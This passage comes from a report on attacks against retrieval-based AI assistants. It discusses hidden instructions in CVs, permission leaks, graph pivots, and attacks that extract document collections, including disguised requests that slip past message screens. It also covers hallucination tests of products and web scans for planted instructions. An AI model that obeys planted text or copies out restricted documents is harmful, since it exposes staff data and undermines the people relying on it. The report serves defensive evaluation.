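|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
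| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

In every row, repetition helped the attacker less than the formula predicts. A likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard cases. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average is 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts in each scenario would succeed in only about one scenario in ten. Sending the same text to the same model repeatedly also helps the attacker less than trying a new text each time.

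Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Attackers can learn from their failures and share texts that work. In Dziemian's study, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. An applicant might get only one try per vacancy, but she could test her text at home on the same commercial model. If she posted a working text online, later applicants could use it without doing their own testing.

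The reported success rate also depends on whether a developer counts successful attacks or compromised targets. In one of its browser tests, Anthropic gave its own adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported the share of attacks that succeeded. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* puts that share at 1% and calls it a meaningful risk. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher.

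### Whether a low success rate is enough

Supporters of training and screening can point to rapid progress. On Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts, attackers' success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 in about two months. Safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 in a browser from 31.5% to 0.5%. Many tests also give attackers advantages that few would have in practice, such as seeing the whole conversation or having unlimited computing power. Companies already accept some risk of phishing and card fraud, and they could treat hidden instructions the same way if they can detect and undo the damage. This approach also lets the assistant keep doing the work the company bought it for.

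The first argument for restrictions is that earlier defences once looked just as good. Most of the 12 that Nasr and colleagues attacked had originally reported attack success rates near zero. No number of failed attacks can prove that the next one will fail too. Dziemian and colleagues found a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests a weakness that many models share. They call for designs that limit what an assistant can do, even though some of them work for companies that rely heavily on training. Schneier welcomes the results for Opus 5 but regards prevention as impossible in the general case. A restriction enforced by ordinary code works regardless of the planted text, as long as the code is correct and covers the action in question.

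Much of this disagreement depends on how much harm a single successful attack would do. If a hidden instruction gets a weak candidate an interview, the interviewers will probably notice, so a 2% success rate may be tolerable. If it sends personnel files to a stranger, the disclosure can't be undone, and even the lowest published attack success rates are too high for an assistant that reads thousands of outside documents. The company should block actions this harmful in code and use training and screening to reduce the lesser harms.

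### An assistant with no tools

Suppose the company removes the HR assistant's tools, so that it can only retrieve passages and answer questions. The company also stops the application from loading images or displaying links from the model's output, since these could carry data out. A hidden instruction can then no longer send personnel files to an applicant, but it can still change what the HR officer reads. It might make the assistant praise a weak candidate, leave out a strong one or give a uselessly vague answer.

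Training and screening would make this less likely but would not rule it out. They would also do little against a planted falsehood. The classifier Rai trained, for example, caught almost none of the PoisonedRAG passages. Xu and colleagues point out that neither detection nor a better-behaved model prevents someone from poisoning the corpus, so the company also needs to check where documents come from before adding them.

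Restricting actions adds little here, because the assistant can take hardly any. But the company could limit what each CV can influence. The model could score one CV at a time, with no other candidate's documents in the context, and ordinary code could rank the scores. A hidden instruction might then raise its author's score, but it couldn't change the other candidates' scores. The officer would still have to read the CVs at the top of the list.

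## Experiments on access control and document extraction

Unlike a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, employees have accounts on the HR assistant, and they can misuse them in two ways. The first is permission leakage, where an ordinary employee receives text from a folder that only directors may read, such as the redundancy folder. One case is enough to prove it. The second is document extraction. For example, an HR officer who may read every personnel file, and normally opens a few a week, might get the assistant to print several hundred before she leaves for a competitor. This breaks no permission, so a tester has to measure how much text the assistant releases and compare it with what the company meant to release.

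A permission filter should stop leakage completely. It only partly prevents extraction, because it keeps the officer from copying files that are closed to her but not files she is allowed to open.

### Asking for another department's documents

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) measured leaks between departments that share a system that doesn't check permissions. They created 100 documents each for a finance, an engineering and a legal department, with some overlap in subject. They asked 300 questions as users from one department looking for another's documents. A question counted as a leak if the search returned at least one passage the user wasn't allowed to read, whatever the model then wrote.

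Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of these questions led to a leak, and none did with the check. Another 90 questions contained an instruction meant to override the rules, for example by claiming a different role. Depending on the set-up, 62% or 80% of them led to a leak without the check, and none did with it. The instructions apparently did not help the attacker, perhaps because the extra wording made the questions less similar to the documents.

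The 98% to 100% figure applies to people who deliberately look for restricted material. An employee who asks about parking will rarely receive a passage about redundancies. Arceo and Narsing found that 52% of queries leaked in a separate test, which used artificial vectors that made the tenants' documents look very alike.

If the 300 questions were a random sample, finding no leaks would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 1%. The mechanism is better evidence than the count that the system prevents leaks, because ordinary code limits what the user may search before the model receives anything. This check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took three to seven seconds to answer.

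With the check in place, Arceo and Narsing found no leaks, whether the user's own software or the server ran the assistant's steps. But a user can alter software on her own machine to skip the check, which returns the leak rate to its original level. Running everything on the server prevents this, though it added about three seconds to each answer. Both researchers work at Red Hat, and they present OGX, the open-source system they tested, as the solution. This potential conflict of interest probably doesn't matter much, because the results are unsurprising.

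### Checking before or after the search

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on defences, reports that post-filtering, which checks permissions only after the search, exposes unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. The survey credits this figure to a 2026 paper by Namboothiri.

The survey doesn't explain whether "exposes" means that the model received restricted passages or only that the retriever fetched them. If the model received them, the filter either failed or ran too late. If the retriever only fetched them, a working filter removed them before they reached the model. This second reading fits Arceo and Narsing's results better, since their post-filter let nothing through. On that reading, 86.1% is the share of queries in which only the filter kept a restricted passage from the model, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a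 leak rate.

Post-filtering can leave the system without permitted passages it needs to answer a question. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many passages as they needed, removed the forbidden ones and checked how many of the relevant permitted passages were left in the top five. The system found all of them with 100 passages in the corpus, but only 10% with 1,000, 1% with 10,000 and 0.2% with 50,000, because other tenants' documents had filled the places. Recall fell in exact inverse proportion to corpus size, which would be unlikely to happen with real documents, so these numbers are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

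A post-filtered assistant could therefore pass every leak test and still tell staff that the handbook doesn't cover redundancy pay. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the permission condition during the search, which has the same effect as pre-filtering.

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared two ways of building such a check. In the split design, one store holds the vectors and another holds the permissions, and the application combines the results. In the unified design, a single PostgreSQL database holds both and applies the permission condition as part of the search. In a test with 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants, the split design leaked in 2 of 1,000 queries and the unified design in none.

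If both designs received 1,000 queries, the split design leaked twice and the other never did. Even if the two designs were equally likely to leak, both leaks would come from the split design about a quarter of the time. The leaks also came from filter bugs that Budigi and Sirigiri simulated, so the 0.2% rate depends on which bugs they included and doesn't estimate how often real applications fail.

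The case for the unified design has to rest on how it works. Application code may run a search from a dozen places, and a programmer can forget the filter in one of them. A rule inside the database applies to all of them. However, Budigi and Sirigiri's example query contains the tenant condition in its own text, where a programmer could just as easily leave it out. PostgreSQL also offers row-level security, which attaches the condition to the table, and the database then adds it to each query from an ordinary account. An HR department should ask its supplier whether its system uses row-level security or relies on a condition written into each query.

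### Letting a language model decide who may ask

Exact filters need a label on every document, and writing and maintaining those labels takes a lot of work. In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could enforce access rules from a plain description of each role. Their documents were 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, each labelled with the character classes that can cast it. Of the 389 test questions, the system was supposed to block 261, such as a wizard asking about a healing spell, and answer the other 128.

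Before ARBITER searches, a language model works out which roles the question might come from and compares them with the user's role. The system also adds this role to the search query. After the model has written an answer, a separate model checks it against the retrieved passages, and a final prompt checks whether a person in this role should see the answer. The comparison system used a static filter that matched the user's role against each spell's labels.

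Lorenzo and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.89 for ARBITER with its best model and 0.93 to 0.94 for the static filter. F1 combines precision (here, the share of blocked questions that deserved blocking) with recall (the share of forbidden questions that the system blocked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The two F1 scores are close, but F1 gives equal weight to a missed block and an unnecessary one, which an HR department would not do. The published precision, recall and numbers of questions are enough to calculate each type of error separately.

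| Model | Forbidden questions let through, ARBITER | Forbidden questions let through, static filter | Permitted questions blocked, ARBITER | Permitted questions blocked, static filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9% | 2% | about 28% | about 25% |
| Phi-4 14B | 12% | 7% | about 29% | about 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 1% | about 46% | about 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 2% | about 63% | about 20% |

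With Qwen, ARBITER let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions, while the static filter let through about 5. Llama let through the fewest forbidden questions under ARBITER, but it also blocked most of the questions it should have answered.

Lorenzo and colleagues give two reasons why the filter made mistakes even though it was exact. The retriever discarded passages below a similarity cut-off, so some permitted documents never reached the model. And when the filter had correctly withheld a spell, the model sometimes described it anyway from what it had learned in training, because the rules of the game are public. No restricted document leaked in those cases. A model that has never seen a company's personnel files can't reproduce them from memory, so the static filter would probably let less through in an HR department than it did here.

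The models also differed in which check worked better. Qwen blocked 60% of the forbidden questions when it judged only the question and 87% when it judged only the answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 85% for the question and 44% for the answer. A company that changed its model would have to test both checks again.

Filters that infer permissions from language are also sensitive to how a question is worded. Liu and colleagues cite a confidentiality filter by Byun and others whose recall fell to 74.35% when users left out the project's name. An employee worried about redundancies won't know the project's code name, so she will ask whether her office is closing.

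Lorenzo and colleagues accept that their approach may not suit organisations that need absolute guarantees. A model's judgement could still be useful in addition to an exact filter, to catch mislabelled documents. Replacing the filter with a model means accepting some rate of error in a problem that programming can fix.

### Wrong, missing and outdated permissions

An access filter can enforce only the permissions recorded in the document labels. In an experiment with 192 documents, Liu and colleagues found that pre-filtering kept unauthorised documents away from the model as long as the labels were complete. When they removed 12.5% of the labels and had the system treat unlabelled documents as open to everyone, word-for-word copying of restricted text returned, at rates of 9.4% to 12.5%. The leak rate was close to the share of missing labels, which suggests that no later step stopped unlabelled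 documents.

The obvious remedy is to treat an unlabelled document as closed. Missing labels then cause unnecessary refusals, which staff will report, whereas few people report that they can read too much. Closing unlabelled documents doesn't help when a label is present but wrong. If an HR department holds 2,000 restricted files and 1% are mislabelled as open to all staff, 20 files are exposed. A test that tries 50 restricted files at random has about a 40% chance of including at least one of those 20. Comparing each file's label with the folder it came from would be faster and would cover all 2,000.

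Labels also go out of date. If an HR officer moves to the sales team and the assistant's index copies permissions overnight, the index still lists her as an HR officer until the next copy. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between the update to a document's details and the matching update to its vector in their split design, and no gap in the unified one. A gap of a few milliseconds is far too short to matter in the HR example, but copying jobs that run hourly or nightly, or that fail without anyone noticing, can leave much longer ones.

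Arceo and Narsing's guarantee doesn't cover this case. They assume that the login system identifies each user's tenant correctly and that a document's ownership never changes after it enters the index. This is reasonable for separate customers, whose documents rarely change hands, but much less so within one company, where people change jobs and managers share folders.

The system can avoid stale copies by looking up permissions when the user asks a question. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the documentation for an open-source permission service, describes two ways to do this. The application can check whether the user may read each fetched passage, or it can request the full list of documents she may read and keep only passages from those documents. In both cases the model receives only the permitted passages. Because the check follows the search, a company that uses this pattern also has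 to watch for the empty results that post-filtering produces. If it stores the list to save time, the list can go stale too.

### Links between documents

Some systems combine vector search with a knowledge graph, which represents people, offices and projects as points and the relations between them as links. These systems find a few passages by similarity, identify the people and things mentioned in them, and follow the links to related material. This helps with questions that need several facts.

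Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, describes how the links in a graph can undo a permission check. The system starts from a passage that the user may read and follows links into a sensitive part of the graph. This leak doesn't occur when the system uses vector search alone. Thornton proposes to measure how likely the leak is, how much worse it is than with vector search, and how many links the system crosses before it reaches restricted material.

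In the HR corpus, an employee might ask who manages the Leeds office. The answer is in the staff directory, which she is allowed to read. But the directors' plan to close the office is linked to the same node in the graph. If the filter checks only the passages from the first search, the system follows the link and adds the plan to the context. This can happen without a planted document, because many names in large companies appear in both open and restricted documents.

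The check therefore has to apply at every step along the graph and to the links themselves. A link between "Leeds office" and "closure" reveals the secret even if the system never opens the document behind it, so each link needs the permissions of the document it came from. This multiplies the number of labels, and the check is still only as reliable as its labels. According to Liu and colleagues, defences for these combined systems remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels are randomly wrong.

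### Cached answers and revealing refusals

Applications often store answers to avoid generating them twice. Suppose a director asks whether the Leeds office will close, and the application stores the answer under the text of the question. An employee who later asks the same question receives the stored answer without a search, so the permission filter never runs. Storing the answer under both the question and the user's permissions prevents this.

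Long conversations have the same weakness as stored tool results. If the assistant checks permissions only when it fetches a passage, the passage stays in the context after the user loses access to it. Arceo and Narsing identify both as routes for leaks and propose checking permissions again at every turn. They report no leak rate for either route. A tester can check for leaks by asking the same question from two accounts, starting with the one that has access.

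A system can also reveal that a document exists without quoting any of it. In a related attack called membership inference, someone questions the system to work out whether a particular document is in the corpus. A defence by Abouelenein and Torki, which Liu and colleagues cite, reduced the accuracy of an attack of this kind from 70.22% to 53.60%. Guessing would score 50% if half the documents in the test were in the corpus. The defence also lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 2.6%.

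This kind of attack works only if the document affects the answers, so a pre-filter defeats it if files a user can't read never change that user's output. The attack can still work if another component reacts to the file, such as a check that blocks a finished answer because of what a restricted passage contains. ARBITER's first check avoids this problem because it looks only at the question and the role, and would give the same refusal if the folder didn't exist.

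Response time can also reveal that a permission check blocked a request. Arceo and Narsing designed their system to refuse forbidden requests without calling the model, which saves money. But a user who normally waits several seconds and now gets an immediate refusal can tell that she has hit a permission check rather than an empty folder. Their threat model excludes timing attacks. A company concerned about them could treat a forbidden collection as an empty one and let the model answer as usual. This requires one unnecessary model call but makes the two cases much harder to tell apart.

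Published rates for refusals that reveal the existence of restricted documents are hard to find, and the rate would depend on how each company words its error messages. A tester needs to ask the same questions with the restricted folder present and with it removed, and look for any difference in the replies.

### Extracting a collection one question at a time

In document extraction, the attacker is a user who passes every permission check. Only 16 of the 118 defence papers that Liu and colleagues mapped consider such a user, although anyone who sells access to a database or gives it to staff has to consider one.

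*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) describes the best-known attack. It exploits the same tendency as a hidden instruction in a CV, except that the user types the instruction herself. One part of her message determines which passages the retriever fetches, and the other tells the model to repeat what it has received. She collects new passages by changing the first part each time.

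Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, compared this attack with five others under the same conditions. They ran the main tests on six language models, added eight more in a smaller test, and used four collections: scientific claims, medical articles, financial questions and the Enron emails. Qi and colleagues had not published their list of questions, so Zhang and colleagues had a model write new ones, which means their results test the method but don't reproduce the original experiment. Each attacker could send 200 messages, saw only the replies and knew roughly what the collection was about. The tests used no permission filter.

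The system fetched five passages per message, so an attacker could collect at most 1,000 different passages. A passage counted as leaked if the reply reproduced more than half of it in the original order. The table gives the share of those 1,000 that leaked from the Enron emails, the closest of the four datasets to an HR corpus. Two other attacks did best: *Pirates of the RAG*, which explores the collection through keywords, and RAG-Thief, which builds new questions from text that has already leaked.

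| Model | Spill the Beans, new questions | Most effective of the six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.4% | 88.3% (Pirates of the RAG) |
| GPT-5.1 | 36.8% | 83.2% (Pirates of the RAG) |
| o4-mini | 38.4% | 73.7% (Pirates of the RAG) |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.4% | 70.2% (Pirates of the RAG) |
| Qwen3 235B | 43.9% | 65.3% (RAG-Thief) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8% | 64.4% (RAG-Thief) |

The highest figure, 88.3%, amounts to about 880 of the 577,401 emails, or 0.15%, because these percentages are not shares of the whole collection. The same attack on the same model extracted about 500 of the 3,633 medical articles, or 14%. A small collection is therefore at much greater risk from 200 messages than a large one, and an HR department's confidential files are usually a small collection.

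Attackers can also extract more of a collection by sending more messages. In a longer run, *Pirates of the RAG* covered 30.4% of a collection after 500 messages, 62.7% after 2,000 and 83.7% after 6,000. The last thousand messages added only 1.5 percentage points, because by then the retriever mostly returned text the attacker already had.

No attack was best in every test. On the Enron emails, *Pirates of the RAG* extracted only 6.8% from DeepSeek-V3, while RAG-Thief extracted 64.4%. A company that had tested that model with only the first attack would have greatly underestimated how much could be extracted.

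### What drives extraction

Zhang and colleagues found that they could predict the result fairly well from two numbers:

share leaked ≈ share of messages that trigger a leak × share of possible passages that the messages reach

For the *Spill the Beans* attack on DeepSeek-V3 and the Enron emails, 49.5% of the messages triggered a leak, and together the messages reached 78.4% of the 1,000 possible passages. The product of these two percentages is 38.8%, the same as the observed figure. The match is usually close, though not always this good.

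Some of this is arithmetic, because models tended either to repeat whole passages or to refuse, so a successful message usually extracted everything the system had retrieved for it. The more important finding is that the two numbers are nearly independent, so a company can work on either one.

The choice of model mainly affects how often messages cause a leak. Zeng and colleagues' attack from *The Good and The Bad* reached more than 80% of the possible Enron passages on every model, but Gemini 3 Flash leaked in response to 88.5% of the attack's messages and DeepSeek-V3 to 0.2%. DeepSeek-V3's low rate was specific to that request. RAG-Thief succeeded against it, so the model was no safer in general.

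Models that scored higher on a test of following instructions also tended to leak more often. The correlation was 0.58, so instruction-following accounts for about a third of the variation in leakage. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that one causes the other, but a causal link is plausible because developers work hard to make models do what users ask, and "repeat the passages above" is a user instruction like any other.

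Faithfulness has a similar effect. Systems whose answers followed the retrieved passages more closely also leaked more of their text. An HR department may want its assistant to rely on the handbook rather than on what the model learned in training, but this also makes the handbook easier to copy.

Some products also use a model to reword each question before the search. In LeakDojo, the rewording raised the number of passages that attackers reached, because it improved their poorly worded questions as well as those of ordinary users. Re-ranking the passages had no clear effect.

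In *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu, Zhang and Wang found that retrieval systems that use a knowledge graph may leak less of the original text but are much more vulnerable to having names and relationships extracted. The total extracted rose as they increased the number of queries from 50 to 250. A test that counts copied text would miss this kind of leak, though for an HR department, a list of who has complained about whom could be worse than a few paragraphs of the complaints.

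### What reduces it

The simplest defence is to screen each message before the search. Zhang and colleagues used a small model to find and remove attempts to extract text, which worked extremely well against the original attacks. They then wrote new attacks that disguised the same request as an ordinary task, and tested them against the screen alone and against the screen combined with a filter that blocked replies too similar to the retrieved passages. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V3 on the financial collection, using the more successful of their two disguises.

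| Source of the questions | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, message screen | Disguised attack, message screen | Disguised attack, both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spill the Beans, new questions | 57.5% | 0.2% | 59.6% | 26.5% |
| Pirates of the RAG | 48.7% | 0.2% | 57.9% | 26.9% |
| RAG-Thief | 30.3% | 2.0% | 23.1% | 9.0% |

The message screen detected the blunt wording of the published attacks, not extraction itself. Once the wording changed, two of the three attacks did better with the screen in place than the originals had done without it. Adaptive attacks on defences against hidden instructions showed the same pattern.

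The reply filter roughly halved the remaining leakage. It looks for copied text, so it does little to stop someone who asks for a paraphrase. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker could still recover many of the facts even when a filter blocked all copying.

In LeakDojo, condensing the passages before the answering model receives them considerably reduced extraction but made the answers less faithful to the documents. Liu and colleagues cite a similar result from Zeng and colleagues, in which a strict cut-off distance reduced copying but also lowered the score for useful answers from 0.39 to 0.13.

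Limiting how much each user can retrieve is a simpler defence and harder to evade. A user who sends N messages to a system that fetches k passages each time can't extract more than N × k passages, however she words them. With k at 5 and a limit of 40 messages a day, an HR officer could copy at most 200 passages a day. Zhang and colleagues kept to 200 messages partly because a larger number might attract an operator's attention, which assumes that the operator monitors message counts. A weekly limit on how many different personnel files one account can reach would be better still. It would hardly affect an officer who opens a few files, but would stop someone leaving for a competitor long before she had copied several hundred.

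## Tests of commercial products and measurements of the open web

In most laboratory experiments, researchers choose the retriever, the prompt and the language model. When a company buys a finished assistant, the vendor has already decided how to split documents, how many passages to fetch, what standing instructions the model receives and which filters run before and after it. The company often can't find out what the vendor chose. A product test measures the combined effect of these choices, as staff will experience it.

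A product can behave very differently from the model inside it. In the DeclineCraft experiments, Gemini 3 Flash declined 71.3% of unanswerable questions after one search. In a product test from August 2026, Google's own retrieval service, running the same model, declined only one of 54. A buyer could not have predicted the second result from the first. However, the tests used different questions and prompts, so they don't prove that the service made the model worse.

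The drawback is that an outside tester sees little more than the question and the answer. If the HR assistant invents an adoption-leave policy, the search may have returned misleading passages, the model may have failed to follow an instruction to decline, or the vendor may never have given it one, and each of these faults needs a different repair.

### Eighteen questions the documents didn't answer

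In the August test, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026, *Why RAGs Hallucinate*) compared retrieval products from OpenAI (running GPT-5.4), Google (Gemini 3 Flash) and CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6). They took 1,000 short factual questions from a public set, collected one web document for each, and uploaded all 1,000 documents to each service. They then asked every question three times, each time in a new session.

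For 18 of the questions, the collected document turned out not to state the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues kept these as gap questions. As with the adoption-leave question, the corpus contains a document on the right subject, but the document lacks the needed fact.

A small language model sorted the replies into answers and refusals. Three larger models then graded the answers without being told which product each came from. The last column of the table is calculated from the refusal counts in the paper.

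| Product | Accuracy when answering | Gap questions answered, of 54 trials | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.5% | 9 (16.7%) | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 98.0% | 12 (22.2%) | about 2% |
| Google Gemini | 97.0% | 53 (98.1%) | about 0.1% |

The products were nearly equal in accuracy on the questions they answered. Across all the questions, Gemini had the highest share of correct answers, at 96.8%, and CustomGPT.ai the lowest, at 86.6%. Do Rosario and colleagues instead subtracted four points for each wrong answer and each answer to a gap question, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.8. OpenAI came first at that penalty and at every other they tried, from 1 to 9. Gemini and CustomGPT.ai were too close to separate at a penalty of 4.

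OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai answered similar numbers of questions that the documents didn't cover, but CustomGPT.ai declined about five times as many questions that the documents did cover. An HR department would probably prefer OpenAI's pattern of responses.

### Why a correct answer can still fail

Of the 74 answers that the three products gave to gap questions, 45 were factually correct. They still count as failures, because a reader would wrongly assume that the documents supported them. The other 29 (39%) were wrong, compared with 2% to 3% of all the answers the products gave.

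A model can't have learned an unpublished leave policy in training, so a product that hardly ever declines might give the HR department a much higher share of false answers. This is a hypothesis from Do Rosario and colleagues, who didn't test private documents. Results from their comparison system, GPT-5.4 without any documents, give it some support. That system attempted 84% of the questions and got only 34% of those right, so a lack of knowledge did not reliably make it decline.

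### How much weight the comparison can bear

The three researchers are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, which has the lowest gap rate in the table. They disclose the affiliation and released the logs so that others can recalculate the results. Their product also doesn't have the best result on their main score. The conflict of interest may have affected the paper's emphasis more than its numbers, since the paper gives far more prominence to the gap rate than to the answerable questions that CustomGPT.ai declined.

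The products also received different prompts. OpenAI's and Google's services got a message with instructions to rely on the documents and wording for a refusal. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept such a message with each request, and the researchers discovered only afterwards that it had never received the instruction to decline. This should have helped the two competitors, so it can't explain CustomGPT.ai's low gap rate. But the test compares one product's default behaviour with that of two products that had instructions to decline. A stricter prompt might have lowered Gemini's 98.1%, as it lowered GPT-4o's rate in Foo and colleagues' experiment.

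The small number of gap questions is a bigger problem. The published 95% interval for CustomGPT.ai, 9.0% to 28.7%, treats the 54 trials as independent. But a product that answers a question once will probably answer it again, so three repeats of 18 questions carry little more information than 18 questions asked once. CustomGPT.ai answered three of the 18. The method used in the paper, the Wilson interval, gives the range

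(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of independent observations and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 3/18 and n = 18, the interval runs from 5.8% to 39.2%. CustomGPT.ai's true rate could therefore be one in 17 or two in five. OpenAI's product answered four of the 18, which gives 9.0% to 45.2%, so the test can't rank the two. Gemini answered all 18 in at least two of three repeats, and its interval starts at 82%. The gap between Gemini and the other two products is therefore real for questions like these, in this configuration.

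The researchers also tried to work out which component failed, with limited success. CustomGPT.ai shows citations, but it gave none for 258 of the 289 answerable questions it declined. From this, do Rosario and colleagues conclude that the search had found nothing, but a product might also omit citations because it has declined. Google's service reported attaching retrieved text to practically every reply, right or wrong, so those reports don't help explain the errors. OpenAI's service offered no comparable signal. The researchers read the retrieved text itself only in pilot runs, where it contained the answer in a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures.

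### Legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis advertised its legal citations as "100% hallucination-free", and Thomson Reuters made similar claims for its tools. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Stanford University, tested these claims in the spring of 2024 by putting 202 questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

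Eighty of the questions covered general legal research, 70 depended on a place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 rested on a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they couldn't keep only the ones the products answered badly. They pasted each question into the products by hand and scored the answers themselves. Another scorer, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original score on 85.4% of a sample of 48.

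An accurate answer had to be correct and cite sources that supported it. A hallucination was an answer that contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
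| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Measuring hallucinations per question can make a product look safer simply because it gives fewer complete answers.

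The vendors' claims depended on a narrower definition. The links in Lexis+ AI led to real cases. But when the researchers asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, the tool named a real case that a different judge had decided. Checking that the link worked would not have caught this error. The question was in effect a gap question, because no document could have answered it.

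Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues, who could not see inside the product, suspect that it adds citations after writing the answer and suppresses those to overruled cases. If so, a safety feature removed the link that a lawyer needed to catch the mistake.

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without documents. That comparison probably overstates their advantage somewhat, because the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The figures are also more than two years old, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test.

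A later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), put 200 US legal research questions to Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, and compared their answers with those of lawyers. The four products scored within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). In its own press release, Alexi put its accuracy at 80% and the lawyers' at 71%. The test did not include Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's tool, so it doesn't show whether either has improved.

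Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing from the published results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to come from products that did well. Thomson Reuters had also turned down three requests from the Stanford team for access to Westlaw's tool, and granted it only after the first results came out.

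### Searching the web for planted instructions

A product test uses questions or attacks that the tester chooses. To find out what hidden instructions other people plant, researchers have searched public web pages. The most detailed count, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. These addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

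A search for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions found 27,860 matches. Reviewers grouped similar matches and judged whether each text worked as an instruction to an AI system or only discussed one. More than half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The reviewers confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely" filling up with traps for AI agents, and the small share of pages found here supports "slowly".

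Adding results from two search services for internet-connected machines raised the total to 15,387. The table shows the purposes of the instructions, some of which had more than one.

| Aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Keep AI systems from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
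| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract data | 13 |

How many of these instructions are malicious depends on the definition. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, so they count more than half of the instructions as attacks. Yet the most common wording is only a request for random numbers, and site operators planted 78% of all the instructions, in many cases perhaps to annoy software that copies their pages. If the definition covers only attempts to extract data, the share is below 0.1%. Forty-eight instructions promoted job candidates, the category closest to the applicant's CV.

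Google published a similar scan in April 2026. It searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for known phrases, used Gemini to assess whether each one looked out of place on its page, and had people review the results. Google found pranks, attempts to influence AI recommendations and instructions meant to keep AI agents away, but only a few unsophisticated attempts at data theft. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the absolute increase is unknown.

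The results vary with the source of the data. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that it had classed 14.2% of the detections from its own monitoring as attempts to destroy data, while destructive commands made up only about 1% of Khodayari's collection. A security company's monitoring may well pick up more dangerous pages than a general archive does. Unit 42 also gave no totals, so its percentages don't show how common such pages are.

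Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. The links sat behind buttons that offered to summarise a page, but the prompts also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The prompt reaches the assistant only if the user clicks, and it then arrives as the user's own request rather than in a retrieved document, so a filter on retrieved passages would miss it.

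### From planted text to successful attacks

None of these figures measures successful attacks, because a web scan can't show whether a system retrieved a planted instruction, whether the model followed it or whether the resulting action was blocked. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement with 24 planted attempts to win approval from an automated ad reviewer, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a reviewer in use.

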